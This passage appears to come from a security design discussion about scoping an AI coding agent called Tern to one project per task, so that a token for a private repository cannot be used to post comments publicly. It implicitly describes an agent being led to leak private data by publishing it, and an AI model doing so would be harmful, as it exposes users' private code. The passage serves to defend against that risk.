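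They recommend granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. For Tern, the authorization server could issue a token that covers one project for one task. If the developer asks for a fix in the private project, that token doesn't work on the public one, so the repository refuses the comment. To work on both, the developer has to start a new task and get a new token. This is a nuisance when a change spans several projects. The company may have to allow some combinations in advance, but it should avoid combining access to private data with permission to publish.
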